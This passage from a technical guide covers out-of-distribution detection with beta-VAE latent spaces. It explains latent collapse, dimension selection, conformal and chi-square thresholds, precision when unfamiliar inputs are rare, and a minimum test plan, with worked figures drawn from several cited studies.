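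Raising beta pulls the encoder means together and widens the distributions around them. The simplified linear beta-VAE from the section on Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance gives exact numbers. In that model the encoder means of a dimension have variance $1 - c/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the data vary in the dimension's direction and $c$ is the cut-off. With a fixed noise level in the decoder, $c$ is proportional to beta, the encoder variance is $c/\lambda$, and the dimension's KL to the prior averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda/c)$. The table starts from a beta at which $\lambda$ is ten times $c$:

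| Beta, relative to the start | Standard deviation of encoder means | Encoder standard deviation | Ratio | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At five times the starting beta, the training images' means vary no more than the random noise around each mean, and at ten times, the dimension has collapsed. Dimensions with smaller $\lambda$ collapse at a lower beta, so the finer differences between images disappear first.

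The last column suggests a check that needs no OOD images:

1. Encode a set of held-out familiar images.
2. For each image, compute each dimension's term in the KL to the prior.
3. Average over the images, which gives one number per dimension, and sort the dimensions by it.

If a latent dimension's KL divergence from the standard normal prior, averaged over images, is near zero, the dimension has collapsed. A higher average does not guarantee that the dimension is informative. An encoder that outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 for every image has an average of 0.32 nats, even though the dimension carries no information about the image. The variance of the encoder means across images is worth checking too, since it is zero in this case.

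*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) reports that beta-VAEs trained on driving scenes became uninformative as beta approached 1.9. It describes the latent dimensions near mean 0 and log variance 0 as the informative ones. The usual reading is the opposite, because a dimension that stays at those values for every image matches the prior and so carries no information about the image.

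Values of beta from different papers are hard to compare because some programs sum the squared errors over all pixels and others average them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so averaging makes the KL term 3,072 times stronger relative to the reconstruction term at the same beta. The per-dimension KL is a better basis for comparison than beta.

### A sweep over beta on network traffic

Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*, measured how beta affects a nearest-neighbour distance. Their data are records of network connections with 41 features each, not images. They trained on normal records only, with eight latent dimensions, and tested on normal records and attacks. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four training runs, for the average distance to the $k$ nearest training encodings and for reconstruction error:

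| Beta | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 500 | k = 1,000 | k = 5,000 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .941 | .964 | .971 | .974 | .977 | .968 |
| 0.00001 | .945 | .968 | .975 | .977 | .979 | .962 |
| 0.0001 | .943 | .966 | .973 | .975 | .977 | .965 |
| 0.001 | .935 | .958 | .966 | .967 | .969 | .966 |
| 0.01 | .935 | .962 | .968 | .970 | .968 | .964 |
| 0.1 | .911 | .935 | .948 | .951 | .953 | .965 |
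| 0.5 | .751 | .843 | .884 | .899 | .917 | .963 |

Detection by latent distance changes little up to a beta of 0.01 and then gets sharply worse. At 0.1 and above, it is worse than detection by reconstruction error for every $k$ in the sweep. Beta has little effect on detection by reconstruction error. If the decoder ignored the latent space, it would still output something like the average record, and the error would measure distance from that average, which can be a usable score.

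Using more neighbours helps at almost every beta, but much more at high beta. Going from one neighbour to 5,000 adds 0.036 at a beta of 0 and 0.166 at 0.5. This may be partly because Baptiste and colleagues encode each record as a random draw from its encoder distribution instead of using the mean. With eight dimensions like the one in the fivefold row of the earlier table, two draws for the same record are typically 2.8 units apart, as far apart as the means of two different records typically are. Averaging over many neighbours smooths out the noise in the training encodings, but not the noise in the new record's own draw. The random draws could therefore cause some of the fall at high beta, in which case using encoder means would reduce it.

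With a beta of 0, and so no KL term, the distance still reaches an AUROC of 0.977, although Vasilev and colleagues warned that latent positions might mean little without that term. The best result, 0.979, comes from an extremely small beta. This lead of 0.002 is no evidence that a little regularisation helps, because Baptiste and colleagues do not give the spread between runs and picked the best settings by their AUROC on the attacks. For a distance score, it makes sense to start with a weak KL term and strengthen it only if a held-out measure improves.

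### Choosing which dimensions to monitor

The number of latent dimensions also matters. In the sweep over plain autoencoders, the combined score peaked at 64 dimensions. Another option is to train with more dimensions than necessary and score only some of them. Ramakrishna and colleagues did this for a simulated car with a forward-facing camera, where the novel conditions were heavier rain, brighter light and an unfamiliar road.

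They first searched for the latent size and beta that gave the largest mutual information gap. This gap measures how much more information the most informative latent dimension carries about a feature, such as rain, than the second most informative one. The best setting was 30 dimensions and a beta of 1.4, but its gap was only 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the features were barely separated into their own dimensions.

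The next stage selects dimensions by how they react to known changes:

1. Group the training scenes so that mainly one feature varies in each group. One group had rain at 5%, 40% and 50%, and another had brightness at 9%, 25% and 40%.
2. For each pair of consecutive images in a scene, compute every dimension's KL to the prior and take the absolute difference between the two images.
3. Average these differences over the scene.
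4. Compute how much each dimension's average varies between the scenes of a group, and keep the four dimensions that vary most.
5. Merge the lists from all groups, which left five dimensions out of 30.

While the car drives, the detector averages the KL to the prior over those five dimensions and compares it with the values for 2,000 familiar images held out of training. It raises an alarm when unusually high values persist over a window of 20 images. Two single-dimension monitors, one for rain and one for brightness, run alongside it to indicate the cause. On the unfamiliar road, the main detector raised an alarm and the two monitors did not, which correctly indicated a change other than rain or brightness.

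The best detector reached an F1 score of 0.970. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of OOD images found. Three other networks allow a direct comparison, because Ramakrishna and colleagues tested each with five selected dimensions and with all of them:

| Latent dimensions | Beta | F1, five selected | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | .958 | .859 |
| 40 | 1.0 | .847 | .690 |
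| 30 | 1.2 | .949 | .897 |

Selection helped every network, by 0.05 to 0.16. But the selected dimensions of a fourth network, with 40 dimensions and a beta of 1.5, reached only 0.808, so selection cannot rescue a poorly chosen encoder. (The paper also reports a minimum sensitivity for each detector, but its formulas for precision and recall are swapped, so that figure may be a precision. The swap does not affect F1.)

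Processing an image took 74 milliseconds with five dimensions and about 400 with all 30. The camera delivers an image every 77 milliseconds, so the five-dimension detector could keep up but the 30-dimension one could not. The encoder does the same work in both cases, and 30 KL terms take very little computation, so most of the difference probably comes from how the monitoring code was written. A reconstruction-based VAE detector took 53 milliseconds. On average, the five-dimension detector needed 12.6 images, or about a second, to detect a change.

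These results concern KL to the prior, but the same selection can be applied to a distance between encodings by computing it over only the chosen dimensions. The selection requires a training set with labelled conditions. Rain and brightness, which were used in the selection, were also the features that became extreme in most of the test scenes, so only the unfamiliar road tests a change that was not used in the selection.

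An earlier study by the same group shows how selection can mislead. Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, monitored a single latent dimension per feature on nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes. They chose the dimension whose average KL differed most between the training images and a validation set that included the novel condition, so this method needs examples of what it is meant to detect. Each test set had 100 images:

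| Novel condition | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 95% | 1% |
| Heavy traffic | 74% | 10% |
| Pedestrians | 100% | 0% |

The result for pedestrians was perfect, even though none of the VAEs could reconstruct pedestrians. The "pedestrian" dimension may have reacted to vehicles or to busy scenes in general, since the tests for traffic and pedestrians used the same images and every novel image contained both.

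That dimension was also nearly collapsed on familiar images, with a KL below 0.06 for 92% of them. A dimension can thus be almost unused on the training data and still react to something new. Dropping every collapsed dimension protects Mahalanobis distance from noise, but it would have removed the best detector in this experiment. If even a few dozen examples of a likely change are available, it is worth checking how the collapsed dimensions respond to them before discarding any.

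### Shaping the latent space with class labels

Class labels let the training objective say where familiar images belong. Dinari and Freifeld (2022), in *Variational- and metric-based deep latent space for out-of-distribution detection*, start from two weaknesses of fitting one Gaussian per class to a classifier's features. The features are often far from Gaussian, and many OOD images fall inside the region that a familiar class occupies. Their remedy is to train a latent space on top of an existing network with three losses:

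- A KL loss pulls the encodings of each class towards a Gaussian of its own instead of one shared prior.
- A triplet loss brings images of the same class together and separates images of different classes.
- A distancing loss pushes the classes further apart and away from the origin.

*TVAE* (2018), which adds a triplet loss to an ordinary VAE, gives the usual formula. It takes an image $a$, an image $p$ that should be similar to it and an image $n$ that should not, and compares the distances $D$ between their encoder means:

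$$\max\{0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + m\}.$$

If the margin $m$ is 1, a same-class image is 2 units away and an other-class image is 2.5 units away, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the other-class image is at least 3 units away, so it separates the classes only up to the margin. The distancing loss separates them further.

In an ordinary VAE, the familiar images lie around the origin. Dinari and Freifeld instead leave that area free for OOD images. The three losses don't make OOD images land there, but it is plausible that they would, because unfamiliar inputs often produce weak activations in a network, as Müller and Hein describe for plain black images.

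According to appliedAI's (2022) summary, at test time the detector fits one Gaussian per class to the activations of several layers and scores an image by its likelihood under them, weighted by reconstruction error. Dinari and Freifeld used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as familiar data and report state-of-the-art results without training on any OOD images. appliedAI notes that they left out most competing methods that do train on OOD images. Since the score draws on several layers and on reconstruction, the results do not show how much the reshaped latent space alone contributes.

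An earlier method, *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020), also gives each class its own Gaussian in a VAE. *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (2021) reports an average F1 of 0.823 for this method, against 0.645 for a standard classifier's confidence, with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and photographs from ImageNet and LSUN (a collection of scenes) as unknowns. This F1 averages over the ten familiar classes and "unknown", so it also depends on classifying familiar images correctly. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) lists AUROCs for a variant of the method when some classes of one dataset are held out as unknown. The variant reached 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.770 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, against 0.677 and 0.577 for classifier confidence. The classifier used a different network, so part of the gap may not come from the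 latent space.

The prototype VAE from Orglmeister and colleagues allows a closer look at what labels do. It classifies an image by its distances to the learned class centres, or prototypes. If $d_k$ is the distance to the prototype of class $k$, the probability of that class is proportional to

$$e^{-(d_k/2)^2}.$$

The pull towards the correct prototype is proportional to the distance from it, so it weakens to zero as an encoded image approaches. Encoded images stay within a region around the prototype without collapsing onto it, which leaves the decoder enough information to tell them apart. The other terms in the main objective are a reconstruction loss and a KL term towards a Gaussian centred at the prototype.

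One of Orglmeister and colleagues' latent scores treats an image as familiar if its highest class probability is large. This score can detect unfamiliar images that lie between classes, but it can miss those that lie beyond them. If two prototypes are at 0 and 6 on a line, an image at 3 gets a probability of 0.5 for each class and looks unfamiliar. An image at −10 is 10 units from the nearest prototype, yet its highest probability is almost 1 because the other prototype is even further away. When they plotted CIFAR-100 images in the latent space of a CIFAR-10 model, most appeared between the prototypes, where this score is useful. Detecting images further out requires the plain distance or reconstruction error.

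Using the distances directly improved most results over an older prototype VAE that applied a linear classifier to similarity scores. At one latent size, the AUROC of the latent score on similar OOD datasets rose from 0.717 to 0.763 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.499 to 0.673 for ImageNet, but fell from 0.923 to 0.914 for MNIST. No latent size was best for every dataset.

Even with reconstruction error added, the prototype VAE performs poorly when there are many classes. Its AUROC for similar OOD images is 0.653 on CIFAR-100 and 0.696 on ImageNet, while nearest neighbours on classifier features reach 0.799 and 0.808. It also classifies only 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classifying images and estimating the familiar region interfere with each other when they share a latent space. Their good results on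 railway images are consistent with this, since that dataset has only two classes, photographed from similar angles.

Labels also narrow the range of features the encoder has to represent. If two classes differ in shape and all training images have similar lighting, a loss that only separates the classes does not train the encoder to represent lighting, so an image of a familiar shape in strange light can land in the middle of its class. The reconstruction term counteracts this, but only for variation that the training images contain. Label-trained encoders are therefore better suited to detecting new classes than images from a new camera or images with unusual defects.

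*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* distinguishes detectors that use class labels for the in-distribution data from fully unsupervised ones, and comparisons should keep the two separate. The paper's method tries to make encodings compact without labels by compressing the volume they occupy.

### Diagnosing an encoder

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance is much worse than reconstruction error, and most dimensions have an average KL near 0 | Beta is too high | Retrain with beta ten times lower and count the active dimensions again |
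| The same image gets a different score each time | The score uses random draws | Score the encoder means instead |
| A few dimensions supply most of a Mahalanobis distance | Collapsed dimensions | List each dimension's contribution next to the variance of its encoder means |
| Held-out familiar images lie much further from the training encodings than those lie from each other | The encoder has overfitted | Compare nearest-neighbour distances on both sets, leaving out each training image's match with itself |
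| Networks with different random seeds rank the same new images differently | Training has not determined where such images land | Train several networks and compare their rankings |
| The detector misses one known kind of change | No monitored dimension responds to it | Compare each dimension's mean and KL with and without the change |
| New classes stand out, but blur or strange lighting does not | Labels taught the encoder to ignore such changes | Blur or darken familiar images and compare with a VAE trained without labels |

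## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score ranks images by how unfamiliar they look, but a detector also needs a threshold to decide which ones to reject. The safest way to choose the threshold is to use the scores of familiar images that were not used to build the detector. This controls how many familiar images the detector rejects. Measuring how many OOD images it catches requires testing it on OOD images.

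### A percentile of held-out scores

1. Before training, set aside some familiar images from the same source as those the detector will see in use.
2. Train the VAE and fit the distance (its centre, covariance or stored encodings) on the remaining images.
3. Score the held-out images and sort the scores.
4. Put the threshold at the 95th percentile to accept 95% of familiar images, or higher to accept more.

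The threshold has to be set on held-out images because training images score too low. In a nearest-neighbour detector, each training image is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of 0. In a Mahalanobis detector, the centre and covariance fit the training images better than new ones, and the encoder may also have overfitted to the training images. A threshold based on their scores rejects too many familiar images.

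It is easy to set the threshold on the same data used to fit the detector without noticing. In DataEval's software tool *Out-of-Distribution VAE*, one function call trains the network and takes the percentile from the same images. The default percentile is 100, so a single odd training image can determine the threshold. Rouzoumka and colleagues describe setting their radar thresholds on 5,000 independent samples, but the pseudo-code for their Mahalanobis detector takes the percentile over the same samples used to estimate the mean and covariance. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports a related problem, in which Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD case but tended to overfit the calibration set.

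### The conformal version

Conformal methods use the new image's rank among the held-out scores. If $n$ held-out images have scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and the new image scores $s$, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector rejects the image if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false alarm rate one will tolerate. Suppose 19 of 999 held-out images score at least as high as the new one. Then $p$ is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so the detector rejects the image if $\alpha$ is 5% but accepts it if $\alpha$ is 1%.

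This rule rejects a familiar image with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores. If the new image is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the joint ranking (ties can only make rejection less likely). The chance that it lands in the top $\alpha(n+1)$ places is therefore at most $\alpha$.

With 2,000 held-out images and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the rule rejects images that score above the 100th-highest held-out score, which is almost exactly the 95th percentile. The difference between the rule and a percentile cutoff matters more when the held-out set is small. With 50 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector with an $\alpha$ of 1% never rejects any image.

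*VAE-Inf* (2026) sets a threshold on a VAE's latent score in this way, as part of a method for recognising a rare class. The guarantee requires that the scoring rule not change after training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that COPOD in the PyOD package breaks this condition, so the guarantee would not cover a likelihood-path detector that uses this version as its second stage.

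### What the guarantee covers

The false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ is an average over all the held-out sets one might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this is little comfort to someone who has a single, unlucky set. The true rate for a given set follows a known Beta distribution. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, confirmed this on SVHN by drawing 53 separate sets of 10,000 images. For an $\alpha$ of 5%, the formula gives:

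| Held-out images | True false alarm rate for 90% of held-out sets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 2,000 | 4.2% to 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A slightly higher threshold can protect against a held-out set whose scores happen to be unusually low. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for the threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 2,000 held-out images, setting the threshold at the 84th-highest score instead of the 100th gives at least 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most 5%.

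The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the held-out images and new familiar images would be equally probable in any order. A new camera or hospital breaks this assumption. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), conformal guarantees for a classifier held on images from the original source but failed on images from a shifted one. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the shifted images restored the guarantees. For an OOD detector, recalibrating also means counting the new source as familiar, which is right only if the detector isn't supposed to flag it.

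A change in the mix of familiar classes can also violate the assumption. Suppose the detector rejects 2% of images from one class and 8% from another. Its false alarm rate is 5% if the classes are equally common, but 7.4% if the second class makes up 90% of the images.

Video frames are not exchangeable because each one resembles the last. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore combine p-values over their driving detector's 20-frame window, within which they treat the frames as exchangeable. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the evidence after $n$ frames is

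$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon - 1},$$

and they average this over all values of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it to 125. If the p-values are valid at every step given the earlier ones, the chance that $M_n$ ever reaches 100 on familiar data is at most 1%.

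That bound does not apply to the driving detector. Ramakrishna and colleagues add a further accumulation step and tune its threshold by trial runs. They also leave out the 1 in the numerator and denominator of the p-value, so a frame that scores above every calibration image gets a p-value of 0, which makes the evidence infinite.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee does not cover how many OOD images the detector catches. A detector that scored images at random would satisfy it, and with an $\alpha$ of 5% would catch 5% of OOD images.

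### Why the chi-square threshold misfires

Mahalanobis distance seems to offer a threshold without any held-out images. If familiar encodings follow a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, their squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared standard Gaussian numbers, where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions. The cut-offs are then standard values:

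| Latent dimensions | 95%, squared distance | 99%, squared distance | 99%, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 7.3 |

VAE training encourages the encodings to match a Gaussian prior but doesn't guarantee it, so distances predicted from the prior can be wrong even on average. In the earlier example, 48 of the 64 latent dimensions had collapsed, and the encoder means lay about 3.9 units from the origin. The 95% chi-square cut-off for 64 dimensions is 83.7, or 9.1 as a plain distance. A detector using this threshold would accept virtually every familiar image, but also any OOD image encoded within about 9 units of the origin.

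Fitting the mean and covariance to the training encodings corrects the average but not the shape of the distribution, which can still have the holes and clusters described earlier.

The chi-square threshold is too high when familiar images form separate clusters. Suppose half the familiar images lie around −3 and half around 3 in one dimension, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall standard deviation is 3.04, so the 95% cut-off is 5.96 units from the origin. That is almost six cluster standard deviations from the centre of the nearer cluster, so the detector would reject almost no familiar images instead of the intended 5%.

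Heavy tails make a chi-square threshold too low, so it rejects too many familiar images. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) compares the squared Mahalanobis distances of eight-dimensional autoencoder features with the chi-square distribution. The two agree closely for most images, but the features have heavier tails, and a 95% or 99% threshold lies in the tail. For example, suppose a single feature follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom (a bell curve with heavy tails), scaled to variance 1. A threshold based on a normal distribution and meant to reject 1% of familiar images then rejects 2.1%, and one meant to reject 0.1% rejects 0.8%.

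The mismatch can be large in big models. *CACFG* (2026) measures the length of ImageNet encodings from the VAE in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Each encoding of a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 numbers. Almost every sample from a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions would have a length between 125 and 131, but the lengths of the encodings vary much more, reaching 211.

None of this affects the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A detector with an excellent published AUROC can therefore still reject far too many familiar images, or almost none, when used with a chi-square cut-off.

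### An accelerator that switches controllers

Saxena and Scheinker use latent distance to decide when to switch from a learned controller to a safer one. The learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. It is fast, but it may perform poorly on beams unlike those it was trained on. The fallback, extremum seeking, keeps adjusting the magnets according to measured beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator, so it can handle changes, but it may converge slowly.

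Their VAE compresses a beam profile of 16,000 numbers into three latent dimensions. They trained it on 680,000 simulated profiles, with 10,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing. To create unfamiliar beams, they moved one magnet by up to a metre along the beamline and encoded 128 profiles from this drift. The drifted beams gradually left the cloud of familiar ones. On the plot's colour scale, familiar beams mostly have distances of roughly 2 to 4, while strongly drifted beams reach about 5 to 6.

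The score in their formula is the squared distance, but the plot's label is simply "Mahalanobis distance", so it is worth checking which of the two it shows. The choice decides what a 99% chi-square threshold would do:

| If the plotted values are | 99% cut-off | Familiar beams at 2 to 4 | Drifted beams at 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 11.3 | All accepted | All accepted |
| Plain distances | 3.4 | Those above 3.4 rejected | All rejected |

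If the values are squared distances, the accelerator would never switch to the safer controller. In a standard three-dimensional Gaussian, 17% of samples have a squared distance above 5, so the drifted beams would be fairly ordinary in theory. If the values are plain distances, the threshold would detect the drift, but the accelerator might also switch to the safer controller for many familiar beams.

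An empirical threshold avoids the problem, as long as the detector computes the distance the same way for held-out and new beams. With the 10,000 validation profiles, a 1% false alarm rate would put the threshold at about the 100th-highest score. Judging by the plot, this threshold could fall between the two groups. Saxena and Scheinker likewise call the threshold a calibration parameter and choose it from the distances of the training distribution, but they do not give its value. The lower the threshold, the sooner the learned controller would hand over control.

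The study did not measure switching performance, such as the false alarm rate, detection rate or delay before the handover, and it left tests of the complete controller to future work. The plot supports the narrower conclusion that one kind of simulated drift moves beams away from the familiar region.

### Most alarms can be false

OOD images are often rare in use, which makes false alarms more important than a balanced test suggests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, and the FPR95 is 0.26, so the detector catches 74% of OOD images:

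| | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 9,900 | 495 |
| OOD images | 100 | 74 |
| Total | 10,000 | 569 |

Only 74 of the 569 alarms are correct, a precision of 13%. If half the images were OOD, as in many published tests, the same detector would have a precision of 94%.

If both groups of scores are Gaussian with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.95. A stricter threshold that accepts 99.5% of familiar images would cut the false alarms to about 50 and raise precision to 44%, but the detector would catch only about 39 of the 100 OOD images.

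The AUROC doesn't reveal how well a score works at such strict thresholds. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, compare two simulated scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9. Their formulas imply these detection rates:

| Familiar images accepted | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 37% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 4% | 56% |

The first score gives most OOD images moderately high values, while the second gives many of them extreme values and misses others completely. When OOD images are rare, the second score is far more useful.

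One can also control the share of false alarms among all alarms. For a batch of $m$ images, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms below $\alpha$ when the p-values are conformal. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with 5% anomalies and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the procedure detected 0.02% of the anomalies with the first score and 49.5% with the second.

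The procedure needs many held-out images. With 10,000 new images, 2,000 held-out ones and an $\alpha$ of 10%, it must reject either no images or at least 50, because no p-value can be below 1/2,001. If the batch contained only ten OOD images, it would usually miss them all, even if they scored higher than every familiar image. It would need 9,999 held-out images to be able to reject as few as ten.

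### Common errors in testing

| Error | Why it misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the OOD test set | The best of many settings is partly luck, and real users lack those labels | Tune on familiar images or another kind of OOD image |
| Using only easy dataset pairs | Contrast or texture alone may separate them | Add OOD images that closely resemble familiar ones |
| Training with one random seed | Another seed might reverse a close result | Train at least five networks and report the spread |
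| Giving no uncertainty interval | Small test sets produce large chance differences | Resample the test images and give a 95% interval |
| Omitting simple baselines | The encoder may add nothing | Run nearest neighbours on raw pixels |

Tuning on the test set is common in research. Vasilev and colleagues, for example, chose their networks by test AUROC. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) objects that many studies report only an overall AUC or the best accuracy any threshold could reach. Someone inspecting products has to fix the threshold in advance.

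Confidence intervals are often wider than people expect. If a detector catches 74 of 100 OOD images, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 65% to 82%, so another detector that catches 70 is not clearly worse. Novello and colleagues propose corrected versions of AUROC and the false positive rate that are unlikely to overstate performance. For videos or medical scans, one should compute intervals by resampling whole videos or patients, because images from the same video or patient are not independent.

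Baselines should include the methods people would use without a VAE. For example, *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* tests a VAE on survey records against limits on single variables and Mahalanobis distance on the original variables.

Near-miss images lie just outside what the training data cover. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained on simulated rain of up to 50%, then tested one scene in which rain rose from 40% to 60% and another in which brightness rose from 25% to 60%. Such tests are more informative than tests that replace the road image with a handwritten digit.

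### A minimum test plan

1. Split the familiar images into four parts, for training, choosing settings, setting the threshold and final testing. Keep all images from one patient, video or recording session in the same part.
2. Collect at least a few hundred OOD images of each of three kinds: obviously different images, near misses such as a similar class or slightly heavier rain, and familiar content with blur or from another camera.
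3. Fix the score, the settings and the false alarm rate before scoring any of these OOD images.
4. Train five networks with different seeds. Run reconstruction error and raw-pixel nearest neighbours on the same images.
5. Count false alarms on the final familiar images. With 2,000 images for the threshold, 2,000 for the test and a target of 5%, about 100 is normal. More than about 130 suggests that the two sets differ or that something went wrong in the split.
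6. Report AUROC, FPR95 and the share caught at the chosen threshold separately for each kind of OOD image, with intervals. An average would let the easy images hide a failure on the near misses.
7. Estimate how common OOD images will be in use, and work out the expected number of false alarms and catches per day.
8. Once the detector is running, have someone check a random sample of accepted images as well as the rejected ones, since missed OOD images appear only among those it accepts.
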